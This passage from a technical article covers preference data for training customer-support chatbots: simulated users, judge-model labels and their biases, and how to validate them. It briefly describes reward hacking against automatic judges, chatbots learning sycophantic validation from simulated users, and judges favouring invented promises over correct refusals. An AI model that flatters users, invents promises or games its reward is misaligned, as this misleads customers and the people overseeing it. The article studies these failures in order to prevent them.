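| Frozen router, impatient | 55 | 70 | −15 |
| Blocked account, patient | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Average | 64 | 46 | 18 |

Reply A wins by 18 points on average and becomes the chosen reply. The differences have a standard deviation *s* of 20.2, so with *n* = 5 customers the standard error of the average is

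$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{20.2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 9.0.$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 43, so B could still be the better reply. Twenty customers with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 9 and 27. With a single customer picked at random from the table, the label would be wrong one time in five. Using the same customers for both replies also reduces the standard error, which would be 11.8 if each reply had its own five customers with the same scores.

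Pairing the best and worst of several replies makes chance differences larger. If four replies are equally good, and each gets one conversation whose score has a standard deviation of 19 points, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 39 points on average. A small minimum gap like the one Baruch and colleagues used won't remove such pairs. A team could instead rerun the two selected replies with new customers and keep the pair only if the same reply scores higher again.

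A company without logs has to guess how common each fault is among its customers, and running more simulations can't correct a wrong guess. Reply B is better only for the frozen router, but it would be the better reply overall if that fault accounted for more than about 64 per cent of real cases.

### RLVER and the emotion score

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, is the best-known attempt to train a chatbot on a simulated person's feelings. It concerns emotional support rather than customer service. The simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting practical advice or wanting someone to listen. DeepSeek-V3 plays the user. After every chatbot reply, it estimates how this person would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the next message. The conversation ends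 when the user's goal is met, the score falls to zero or a turn limit is reached.

The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

If the score goes from 40 to 55 to 70 and the conversation ends there, the reward is 0.70. RLVER uses this reward directly for reinforcement learning, but a firm could use the same scores to form preference pairs by branching the conversation.

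Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared GRPO with PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, each with and without a written reasoning step before the reply. In the table, "top score" means the user's emotion reached 100, and "failed" means it ended below 10.

| Training | Average emotion | Top score, % | Failed, % |
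|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 2 | 76 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24 | 23 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42 | 9 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26 | 10 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34 | 10 |

The best version scored slightly lower on tests of mathematics and instruction following, and slightly higher on programming. Wang and colleagues also tracked the length of the replies and concluded that the chatbot's score didn't come from writing more.

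Another control used a stricter simulated user who revealed less and was harder to please. Training with this user lowered the best result from 79.2 to 66.4, and without the reasoning step the result fell to 19.8. Chatbots trained with the easier user did better even when tested with the stricter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that almost never pleases the user gets too little feedback to learn from. So a company shouldn't assume that making its simulated customers ruder and more secretive will improve training.

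*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty as the chatbot improves. The simulated users vary in how readily they share information, how upset they are and how much they trust the chatbot, and the chatbot trains more on the combinations where it succeeds about half the time. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on the same benchmark from 53.9 to 79.2, which is 7.2 points higher than it scored when trained on all combinations equally.

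### Did people confirm the gains?

People did not rate the chatbots trained in RLVER. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the main test, and a language model judged the other qualities, such as depth of empathy. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable", but it can't be checked like a sum or a database entry, because there is no correct answer for whether an invented person should feel 70 or 60.

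Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) checked the simulated user against human judgement in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. They showed four annotators 100 conversations and asked whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, the annotators agreed with the simulation 85.3 per cent of the time and with each other 78.5 per cent of the time. This supports the direction of the mood changes but not their size, and the check was done before the training. The paper's better-known result is a correlation of 0.82 with a psychological questionnaire about relationships, but no humans filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 did so from the simulated user's thoughts, which the same model had written.

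A chatbot can also learn bad judgment from a realistic simulated user. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they were not at fault. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found that training on simulated users' reactions can shift how a chatbot judges fault in personal conflicts, if the simulation rewards the replies that users seeking validation prefer. The paper didn't test this with real users. In customer support, the equivalent would be a customer who dropped a phone in water and wants the company to call the damage a defect.

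*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports the missing test with human users, though for a general assistant. The researchers trained copies of one small model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of these assistants. The two middle columns give judge models' scores out of 100.

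| Assistant | With role-playing user | With fine-tuned user | Preferred by people to untrained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1 |

Training an assistant with a simulated user played by a role-playing model raised its score by 20 points when tested with that same user, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly in automated tests, but a larger fine-tuned one did.

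Role-playing users are sometimes useful. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. In a study with 201 people, its assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. Looking ahead from each reply may work better than scoring only the finished conversation, but the two projects differ in other ways too.

### Too polite, too forthcoming

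*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of simulated and human customers in customer service. The study used τ-bench, a set of airline and shop tasks in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a test database. 451 people and 31 language models played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people.

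The table shows how GPT-4o's messages differed from people's.

| Share of the customer's messages, % | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 49.0 | 15.3 |
| Short | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Switch to another approach | 19.1 | 8.4 |

A simulated customer might give a full name, email address, order number and date at once, while a real customer might write only "I need help with a return". Simulated customers also blame the agent less when something goes wrong. A chatbot trained with them gets little practice at asking for missing details or calming someone down.

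Simulated customers also rate conversations more generously than people do. When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's overall rating was higher by 18 per cent of the scale, although it slightly underestimated how often the task had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulated behaviour by describing their findings in GPT-5 mini's prompt. Some features of its behaviour became more like people's, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

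Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers can be either lower or higher than its rate with real people. They chose 18 shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the first difference, because five failures in a row can be bad luck. The overall gap was small, with an average of 45.2 per cent with Americans and 50 per cent with simulated customers, which was fixed by the choice of tasks.

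That average covers groups with different results. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, whose results the simulation also predicted less well. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. They attributed 62 per cent of the failures with real customers to the customer alone, compared with 40 per cent in the simulations. Real customers misunderstand things or do only part of what they meant to do, and pairs from simulations will contain too few of these situations.

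### One model in every role

Suppose the same model writes the replies, plays the customer and judges the result. The chatbot tells the customer with the late parcel that parcels usually start moving again within a day or two. The simulated customer accepts this and says thank you, and the judge is given a polite reply and a happy customer. All three roles rely on the same general assumptions about how couriers work, and none has any information about this parcel, so their agreement is no evidence that the reply is right. Judge models also tend to score their own writing higher.

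Baruch and colleagues argue that using GPT-3.5 in two roles isn't the main danger, because neither role changes during training and any automatic judge invites reward hacking. Freezing the models does keep the training target from moving, which is why Wei and colleagues freeze theirs, but it doesn't correct the models' mistakes. Using a different model in one of the roles would give a better chance of catching them.

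The easiest remedy is to use separate models. The team should also reserve one simulated customer for testing only. In the 283-person study, the assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user but only 12 with the fine-tuned one. This gap was a sign of trouble before anyone asked people.

A database check catches false claims that customers can't detect, but it is an imperfect label. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that passed. Some of these people were probably mistaken about what the agent had done, but the check can also reject a valid solution that its designers hadn't expected.

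Real tickets make simulated customers more realistic. A new service has none of its own, but the company may have emails or complaint forms from another product. Just using real opening messages raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55.4 to 59.9 per cent in the automated part of the 283-person study. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) extracts whole profiles from service dialogues and has annotators check that the dialogue supports each detail. The outcome of a simulated conversation must also depend on what the chatbot says, or training may hardly help, as with FinVolution's simulated calls.

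With enough logs, a company can train a customer model on them. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, did this at the telecoms company Orange with about 87,700 support chats. Volunteers found conversations from a model with only half a billion parameters almost as realistic as real ones, and those from GPT-4o mini the least realistic. A classifier could still tell the small model's conversations from real ones 97.7 per cent of the time, so they differ in ways that people don't notice. A company won't have these logs at launch, but a model trained on them could later replace the invented customers it started with.

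Before the launch, the company can run a small pilot in which people play the customers, as in Zhou and colleagues' study. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a subset of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases, and checking whether the same chatbot still performs better. About 160 conversations with people and 160 simulated ones would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent. The participants should include people who write in different dialects, not just the company's staff. After the launch, the company can compare simulated conversations with real ones. *TRACER* (2026) does this for merchants' customer-service chats by checking their length and how often the customer leaves contact details.

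## Labels from a judge model compared with human labels

A company can also skip proxy signals and ask a judge model directly which of two replies is better. This requires only customer requests and two candidate replies to each, so it works before or after a launch. The labels can be good enough to train on, but overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to whether they are. A judge model that agrees with people on most pairs may still mislabel most pairs of one kind, such as those in which the better reply is a refusal, and training then passes that mistake on to the chatbot.

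### The support prompt and the probability behind the label

The prompt that Xiao and Zhu use for their late-order example lists six qualities of a good reply: it is courteous, clear, concise and positive in tone, addresses the concern directly, and gives helpful information or a solution. The first four concern manner, and none of the six requires the reply to be true or to follow the company's rules. A reply that promised delivery tomorrow morning would satisfy all six even if the parcel had not been sent.

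The judge model answers that it prefers A, which is enough to make a preference pair. But it also assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Xiao and Zhu suggest using these probabilities in training. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.08, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. With *q* for the probability of A and *d* for the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss becomes

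$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d).$$

This loss is smallest when σ(*d*) equals *q*, so a probability of 0.9 gives a target gap of about 2.2 between the scores, and a probability of 0.6 gives a target of only 0.4. Training on ordinary labels would keep widening both gaps without limit. However, the probability expresses the judge model's confidence, and the judge can be very confident about a reply that most customers would dislike.

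Xiao and Zhu consider AI feedback best suited to well-defined tasks, and human feedback better when the judgement depends on subtle context. Customer support includes both kinds of task. For example, whether a customer qualifies for a refund on day 31 is well defined, but only if the judge model has the refund policy in its prompt.

### The early experiments

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made the approach well known. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but a language model compared replies for harmlessness using a short list of written principles. Reinforcement learning from such labels became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), by analogy with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

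In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one model to summarise Reddit posts using human labels and another using a language model's labels. Human evaluators preferred each of them to a model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone about 70 per cent of the time. When the evaluators compared the two with each other, they chose each equally often.

That result made synthetic preferences much more credible. But summaries are a favourable case, because the judge model is given the whole post and can check every claim against it. A judge of support replies often can't see the order, the account or the policy. In later experiments, plain judge labels also gave less encouraging results, even on summaries, and the way developers built the pairs mattered a great deal.

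### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer reply A to reply B, and a judge model flips 30 per cent of the labels at random. A then wins in the 70 per cent of A-labels that survive and in the 30 per cent of B-labels that flip:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62.$$

In general, if a share *p* of people prefer A and the judge flips a share *e*, the labels favour A with probability

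$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Random errors pull the preference towards 50 per cent but do not reverse it as long as the error rate *e* is below one half. The Bradley-Terry gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, and A still ranks first. A team would need about nine times as many labels to be as sure that A beats B as it would be with clean labels.

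Now suppose the judge model flips 60 per cent of the labels for one kind of pair, because it likes warm promises better than correct refusals. For those pairs,

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44,$$

and the labels favour the wrong reply. Collecting more of them only makes the reward model more certain of the wrong order.

Overall agreement with human labels can hide errors concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose refusals make up a tenth of the pairs, and a judge mislabels 60 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of the rest. It still gets 85 per cent of all labels right. A judge with 30 per cent random errors gets only 70 per cent right overall, but it labels most of the refusals correctly.

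Using several judge models helps only with errors that the judges don't share. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. The vote would not correct a bias common to all three, such as a preference for replies that make warm promises.

### Choosing the label before writing the reply

Judge models make many of their mistakes when they have to weigh several qualities at once. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this comparison by choosing the label before the second reply is written. A language model writes one reply, then rewrites it to be better or worse, depending on the chosen label, in named respects such as accuracy or completeness.

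In the kettle example, the shop gives store credit until day 60. The model could keep the apology and tone of a good reply but change the limit to day 90. Nobody needs to judge the resulting pair, because the error is deliberate.

Shen and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L to make the pairs and trained several small reward models on them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one of these models, based on Gemini Nano 1, on the test pairs of three public datasets.

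| Labels used in training | Question answering | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| Judge model only | 56.3 | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| RMBoost only | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| The dataset's own plus judge model | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| The dataset's own plus RMBoost | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |

Adding ordinary judge labels to the existing ones made this reward model worse on all three datasets, while adding RMBoost pairs made it better. But when trained only on RMBoost pairs, which are all a firm without preference data would have, the model never performed as well as it did with the dataset's own labels. The paper calls the datasets' own labels human, but those for general instructions come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings.

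Much of the advantage comes from deciding the label in advance. An older method, RLCD, does this by using one prompt to request a good reply and another to request a bad one. It scored only about a point lower than RMBoost in each column, and RMBoost used about 30 per cent more tokens.

The paper also explains why mistakes on obvious pairs are especially harmful. If 98 per cent of people prefer A, only 2 per cent of human labels favour B. A judge that flips one label in ten raises this to 11.6 per cent, nearly six times as many. The same judge raises the minority share only from 45 to 46 per cent in a pair that divides people 55 to 45. Adding a deliberate fault to one response produces an obvious pair and mostly avoids that error.

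One variant uses a reference reply as the chosen response and has the model write only the worse one. Combined with the datasets' own labels, it beat the ordinary method on two of the three datasets. It seems well suited to firms with transcripts. A support team could use its best agents' replies as the chosen responses, so the model would never have to improve an answer without the relevant facts.

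Every chosen reply would then come from a person and every rejected one from a model, so the reward model could learn to recognise human writing. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a pattern like this can lower a chatbot's scores. They trained a chatbot with DPO on pairs that combined its own replies with those of other models. It averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when the chosen and rejected replies each included both sources. The average fell to 23.4 when every chosen reply was the chatbot's own and every rejected one came from another model, and to 15.9 when the sources were swapped. The support team could reduce the risk by having the model that writes the rejected reply also paraphrase the agent's reply, so that both versions share a style and differ only in the fault.

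### A higher benchmark score and worse training data

The rest of *AIR* tests other choices in building a preference dataset, one at a time. He, Zhang and colleagues collected replies from 17 open models, had another model score them from 0 to 9, built pairs from the scores, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO each time.

The first experiment compared two annotating models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model, scored 94.3 per cent on RewardBench, the best result at the time. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an ordinary language model with a scoring prompt, scored 84.0 per cent. Yet Llama's labels produced the better chatbot on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. The two annotators also differ in size and in how they produce a score, so Llama's lower RewardBench score was hardly the reason its labels were better. The experiment does show that a team can't choose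 its judge model from a leaderboard.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. These are the chatbot's averages over five benchmarks.

| How Llama scored the replies | Chatbot's average |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.0 |
| One reply at a time, short prompt | 43.5 |
| Two replies together, short prompt | 41.5 |
| Two replies together, with detailed guidelines and explanations | 40.3 |

A language model wrote the detailed guidelines, and their general advice about quality probably added little to what Llama had already learned. This may explain why they did poorly even though weighted checklists with general instructions succeeded. A refund policy is different because it contains facts that a judge model can't infer, such as the number of days allowed for a refund.

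He, Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging five Llama scores for each reply and weighting every possible score by its probability. Taking the single most likely score outperformed these methods by 1.9 and 1.4 points, respectively. This is some evidence against relying on a judge's probabilities, although they tested scores for single replies rather than the choice between A and B.

Preference pairs that included earlier conversation turns helped only slightly, and only on the second turn of one test. The benchmarks contain few long conversations, so this finding isn't a good reason for a support team to leave out the history.

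### When the best and the worst make a poor pair

Many methods build pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several drafts. This works well with five drafts, but when Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried up to 200 drafts per prompt in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the trained chatbots stopped improving and in some cases got worse.

The scores of many drafts roughly follow a bell curve. On average, the lowest of five falls about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7. A reply with a score that low is often broken or off topic. Training on such pairs reduced the loss quickly, which suggests that the two replies were easy to tell apart, but the chatbot learned less about what separates a good reply from a mediocre one.

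Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 48.2 per cent on AlpacaEval when the chosen reply scored two standard deviations above the mean (μ + 2σ) and the rejected reply two below it (μ − 2σ). This was about 3 points more than with the best and worst drafts. When the replies were closer, at μ + 2σ and μ + σ, the result was only 34.6 per cent. *AIR* also found that moderate gaps worked best. On its ten-point scale, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave results 5.4 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more, and 1.3 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1. Pairs in which the chosen reply scored at least 8 were the most useful.

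Xiao, Ye and colleagues settle on using the best of all the drafts as the chosen reply and the worst of five random drafts as the rejected reply. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), though for normally distributed scores it lies closer to one standard deviation below (μ − σ). The method still worked, and chatbots improved with more drafts up to a point.

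Support dialogues give another reason to be careful with large numbers of drafts. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains an invented promise, and the judge model always scores that draft highest. The chosen reply would then contain an invented promise about 5 per cent of the time with five drafts and 87 per cent of the time with 200, although the judge is no worse. The recipe doesn't prevent this, because it still takes the highest-scoring of all the drafts.

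### Six judge models that agree with one another

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) generated a large Chinese preference dataset from a list of university subjects. At least five judge models labelled each pair, and the study compared six models' labels with those of three people on 300 pairs.

| Comparison | Average agreement, % | Range, % |
|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 78 | 77–80 |
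| Person with model | 83 | 74–90 |
| Model with model | 93 | 90–96 |

The models agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. Two very different explanations fit the figures. The models may share tastes that people lack, in which case their agreement with each other means little, or they may nearly always be right while people make careless mistakes. If each model were right 96 per cent of the time and each person 86 per cent, with all errors independent, average agreement would be about 76 per cent between people, 83 per cent between models and people, and 92 per cent between models, which is close to what the researchers observed.

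When judge models and human labelers disagree and the models are in the majority, agreement rates can't show which label is right. Someone has to reread those pairs and decide. In a support team, that would be a senior agent with access to the customer's account.

Jin, Shen and colleagues kept only GPT-4's labels in the final *TaP* dataset, without using the panel, and left combining the judges to future work. Chatbots trained on *TaP* mostly did better than chatbots trained on Huozi-RLHF, a Chinese dataset with human labels. But *TaP* has about 15 times as many samples and entirely different prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence about the labels.

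They also showed the judge both replies together, rather than scoring each separately as *AIR* did, because separate scores were often tied. The two findings are compatible, since *AIR* could discard ties and still have plenty of pairs, whereas a firm with a few thousand conversations may not want to lose so many.

### A few human labels to steer the judge

A firm that can afford some human labels may get more from them by showing them to the judge model than by training on them alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked this way on a very large scale. They started from 40 million public preference pairs, which a support team doesn't have, but the procedure itself needs no public data:

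1. People label a small set of pairs carefully, with search engines and other tools.
2. A reward model trained on machine labels takes a test on the human-labelled pairs.
3. The method looks for unlabelled pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong.
4. A group of judge models labels these new pairs. Each judge's prompt contains similar pairs with their human labels.
5. The new labels go into the training data, and the cycle starts again.

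The number of new pairs depends on how badly the reward model did. If *p* is the probability it gave to the reply that people chose, the method fetches

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer adds eight similar pairs, a correct answer at 0.6 confidence adds four, and a correct answer at 0.95 adds one. If the reward model kept scoring false promises above correct refusals, the next round would contain many more refusals.

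Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of the first cycle separately. Filtering extra pairs with judge models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points at very little extra cost. The researchers suspect that the weak result is partly due to the limited ability of the judge models, which dated from 2025 or earlier.

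A separate test concerned what the human annotators could see.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what matters in it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other models and a full set of instructions | 74.2 |

People who saw only the text added hardly more than the judge models did. This is the strongest reason not to send outside annotators support transcripts alone and treat their labels as a gold standard.

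*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents not to reveal private details in messages. For each training prompt, people have already compared two replies and explained their choice. When the agent writes a new reply to that prompt, the judge model reads those explanations before scoring it, which made its judgments more reliable. A support team could do the same for its hundred most common requests. The judge could then use one employee's explanation of why a fee waiver was wrong to score thousands of new drafts.

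### Order, length and familiar style

Judge models tend to favour a reply for its position in the prompt (position bias). The effect on training depends on how developers order the replies. If they always list the same model's reply first, as Lee and Han did when they evaluated their chatbot, the bias is systematic. Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the two replies in random order, which turns the bias into scattered errors. Tamber and colleagues judge every pair in both orders and average the results, as does *TaP*. This takes twice as many judgments but cancels most of the bias within each pair. For example, if reply A leads by 2 points when it comes first and trails by 1 when it comes second, its average lead is only 0.5, and a cautious team would drop the pair.

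Averaging the two orders doesn't correct a judge's bias toward longer replies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compares twelve judges with human labels. Depending on the part of the test, between five and all twelve favoured the longer reply more often than people did. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured length, but a Skywork model didn't. According to the same paper, accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide such differences between judges. A support team can look for the bias by measuring a judge's agreement with human labels only on pairs where people preferred the shorter reply.

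Self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own writing, is harder to measure, because a strong model's replies may in fact be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this difficulty and describes earlier work that used tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from quality. *PRIMEAPE* uses judges from other model families as controls. Suppose people choose a model's replies 50 per cent of the time, unrelated judges 58 per cent and the model itself 65 per cent. The model chooses its own replies 15 points more often than people do, but unrelated judges also choose them 8 points more often, so only the remaining 7 points count as self-preference. This measure was positive for most pairs of related models. The 8 points that all the judges share are just as much of a problem for a firm, because they also make the labels differ from what people prefer.

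In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and judged all the answers. Every model favoured its own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers nor their position explained this preference, and it did not depend on the judges knowing who wrote each answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the image-and-text models it tested, and often a preference for models from the same family. Among Qwen-based models, the judge favoured a different model from the family in nine of twelve pairings.

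A possible reason is that judge models favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence of this preference. Human support agents write in abbreviations, fragments and product codes, so a judge model could rank their replies below smoother ones from almost any model.

The design of *TaP* exposes it to this bias. GPT-4 wrote the prompts for the main dataset, wrote one of the five candidate replies to each prompt, and supplied the labels. Using a judge from another model family would have been safer, though it wouldn't remove the bias toward fluent text that all the families share.

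### Whose preferences count

How often a judge model agrees with human labels depends on who provides them. *TaP* used three annotators, all doctoral students with an interest in computer science. Its six judge models agreed with one annotator 87 per cent of the time on average and with another only 78 per cent. A company that hired only one of them could have reached quite different conclusions about the same judges, depending on which one it hired.

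Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects real differences in preference. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. The correlation between these estimates and a popular reward model's predictions was 0.80 where only one answer was correct and 0.57 where several were acceptable. The reward model had been trained on single choices, which record a 6 to 4 split and a 10 to 0 split the same way.

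Their remedy is to demand a smaller gap between the scores when opinion is divided. If *k* of *n* votes favour A, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2},$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.8 for 9 to 1 and 0 for 5 to 5. Training subtracts this margin from the difference between the scores. Padmakumar and colleagues adapted the idea from Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), who in *Llama 2* used a larger margin when an annotator's preference was stronger. The correlation for questions with several acceptable answers rose to 0.63 and hardly changed for the others. The ten votes came from repeated runs of Llama 3 70B, though, so they may show how unsteady the model is rather than how customers differ. The study was also small.

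In customer support, annotators can agree perfectly with each other and still disagree with customers. For example, a customer who wants a refund the day after a 30-day refund window closes prefers the reply that promises one, while a senior agent prefers the reply that refuses it and offers store credit. Neither is being careless, and averaging their votes would produce a label that represents neither preference.

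It makes more sense to ask each group about what it can judge. Agents with access to the account and the policy should decide whether a reply is correct and permitted. Customers, or people playing them, should decide which of two correct replies is clearer and kinder. A reply that fails the agents' check should lose to one that passes, even if customers prefer it. If customers split evenly between two correct replies, the accurate label is a tie, and the pair can be left out of the training data.

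### A validation study with 400 private pairs

Published results don't show whether a judge model will work on a particular company's conversations. ByteDance's judge models ranked 200 samples much as experts did, but those experts were applying ByteDance's rules. A company can test a judge model on its own conversations by having two annotators label 400 pairs and comparing their labels with the model's.

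The pairs should come from real or realistic requests, with replies written by the chatbot the company intends to train. Two experienced agents label all 400 independently, with the policy and the order record open, and may mark a tie. At three minutes per pair, the 800 judgements take 40 hours. Tamber and colleagues had annotators commit to a choice before showing them an AI-generated comparison of the two replies, which keeps the comparison from influencing the first judgement. The judge model gets the same information as the agents and gets each pair in both orders. The team should use other pairs to improve the judge's prompt, because a prompt tuned on the test pairs will look better than it is.

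If the judge model agrees with people on 70 per cent of the 400 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points either way. The true figure is then probably between 65.5 and 74.5 per cent. Whether that is good depends on how often the two agents agree with each other. In *PrivacyAlign*, pairs of annotators chose the same reply 78.1 per cent of the time, much the same as in *TaP*. A judge at 70 per cent would be somewhat worse than another person, but far from useless.

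The breakdown by type of request matters more. In this invented example, the last column averages the judge's agreement with each of the two agents.

| Type of request | Pairs | Agents agree with each other, % | Judge agrees with agents, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing orders | 120 | 85 | 80 |
| Technical faults | 100 | 78 | 76 |
| Questions about a bill | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| Refunds and waivers the policy forbids | 80 | 75 | 40 |
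| All | 400 | 80 | 70 |

The judge does nearly as well as a person on the first three types but fails on the last, forbidden refunds. Its result there, 40 per cent, comes from only 80 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from 29 to 51 per cent. Another 100 pairs of this type would narrow the range to between 33 and 47 per cent if the result stayed at 40. Its labels for this type may be random or systematically wrong, and either way they should not go into the training data. Because weak spots are usually rare, the team should oversample refusals and weight them down when it calculates the overall figure.

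For yes-or-no questions such as "Does the reply leave out something important?", raw agreement can mislead. The annotators in *PrivacyAlign* agreed on this 75.8 per cent of the time, which looks almost as good as their agreement on preferences. But they marked only 16.5 per cent of replies as leaving something out. Two people who ticked that share of boxes at random would agree

$$0.165^2 + 0.835^2 \approx 72.4\ \text{per cent}$$

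of the time, so the annotators barely beat chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.12. They saw only the two replies and not the records the agent had read, so they had little means of knowing what was missing.

It is useful to compare the judge model with a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply. If that rule agrees with the agents 68 per cent of the time, a judge model that agrees 70 per cent of the time adds very little. Two senior people should also read the pairs on which the judge contradicts both agents, since the agents will have mislabelled some of them.

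Good agreement on 400 pairs doesn't guarantee a better chatbot, because reward hacking can produce kinds of reply that weren't in the sample. At T-Tech, a judge model agreed reasonably well with people on 1,500 pairs but then preferred the chatbot version that did worse with real customers. The final test therefore has to use the trained policy model. The two agents can compare its replies with the old chatbot's on 400 new requests, without knowing which is which. If each request produces one verdict and there are no ties, the new version needs to win about 55 per cent of the comparisons for the result to be statistically significant. A third chatbot, trained on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected replies assigned at random, would show whether the judge's labels made the difference. If the new version wins, a small live trial can then measure whether customers come back within a week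 with the same problem, which the agents can't tell from the text.
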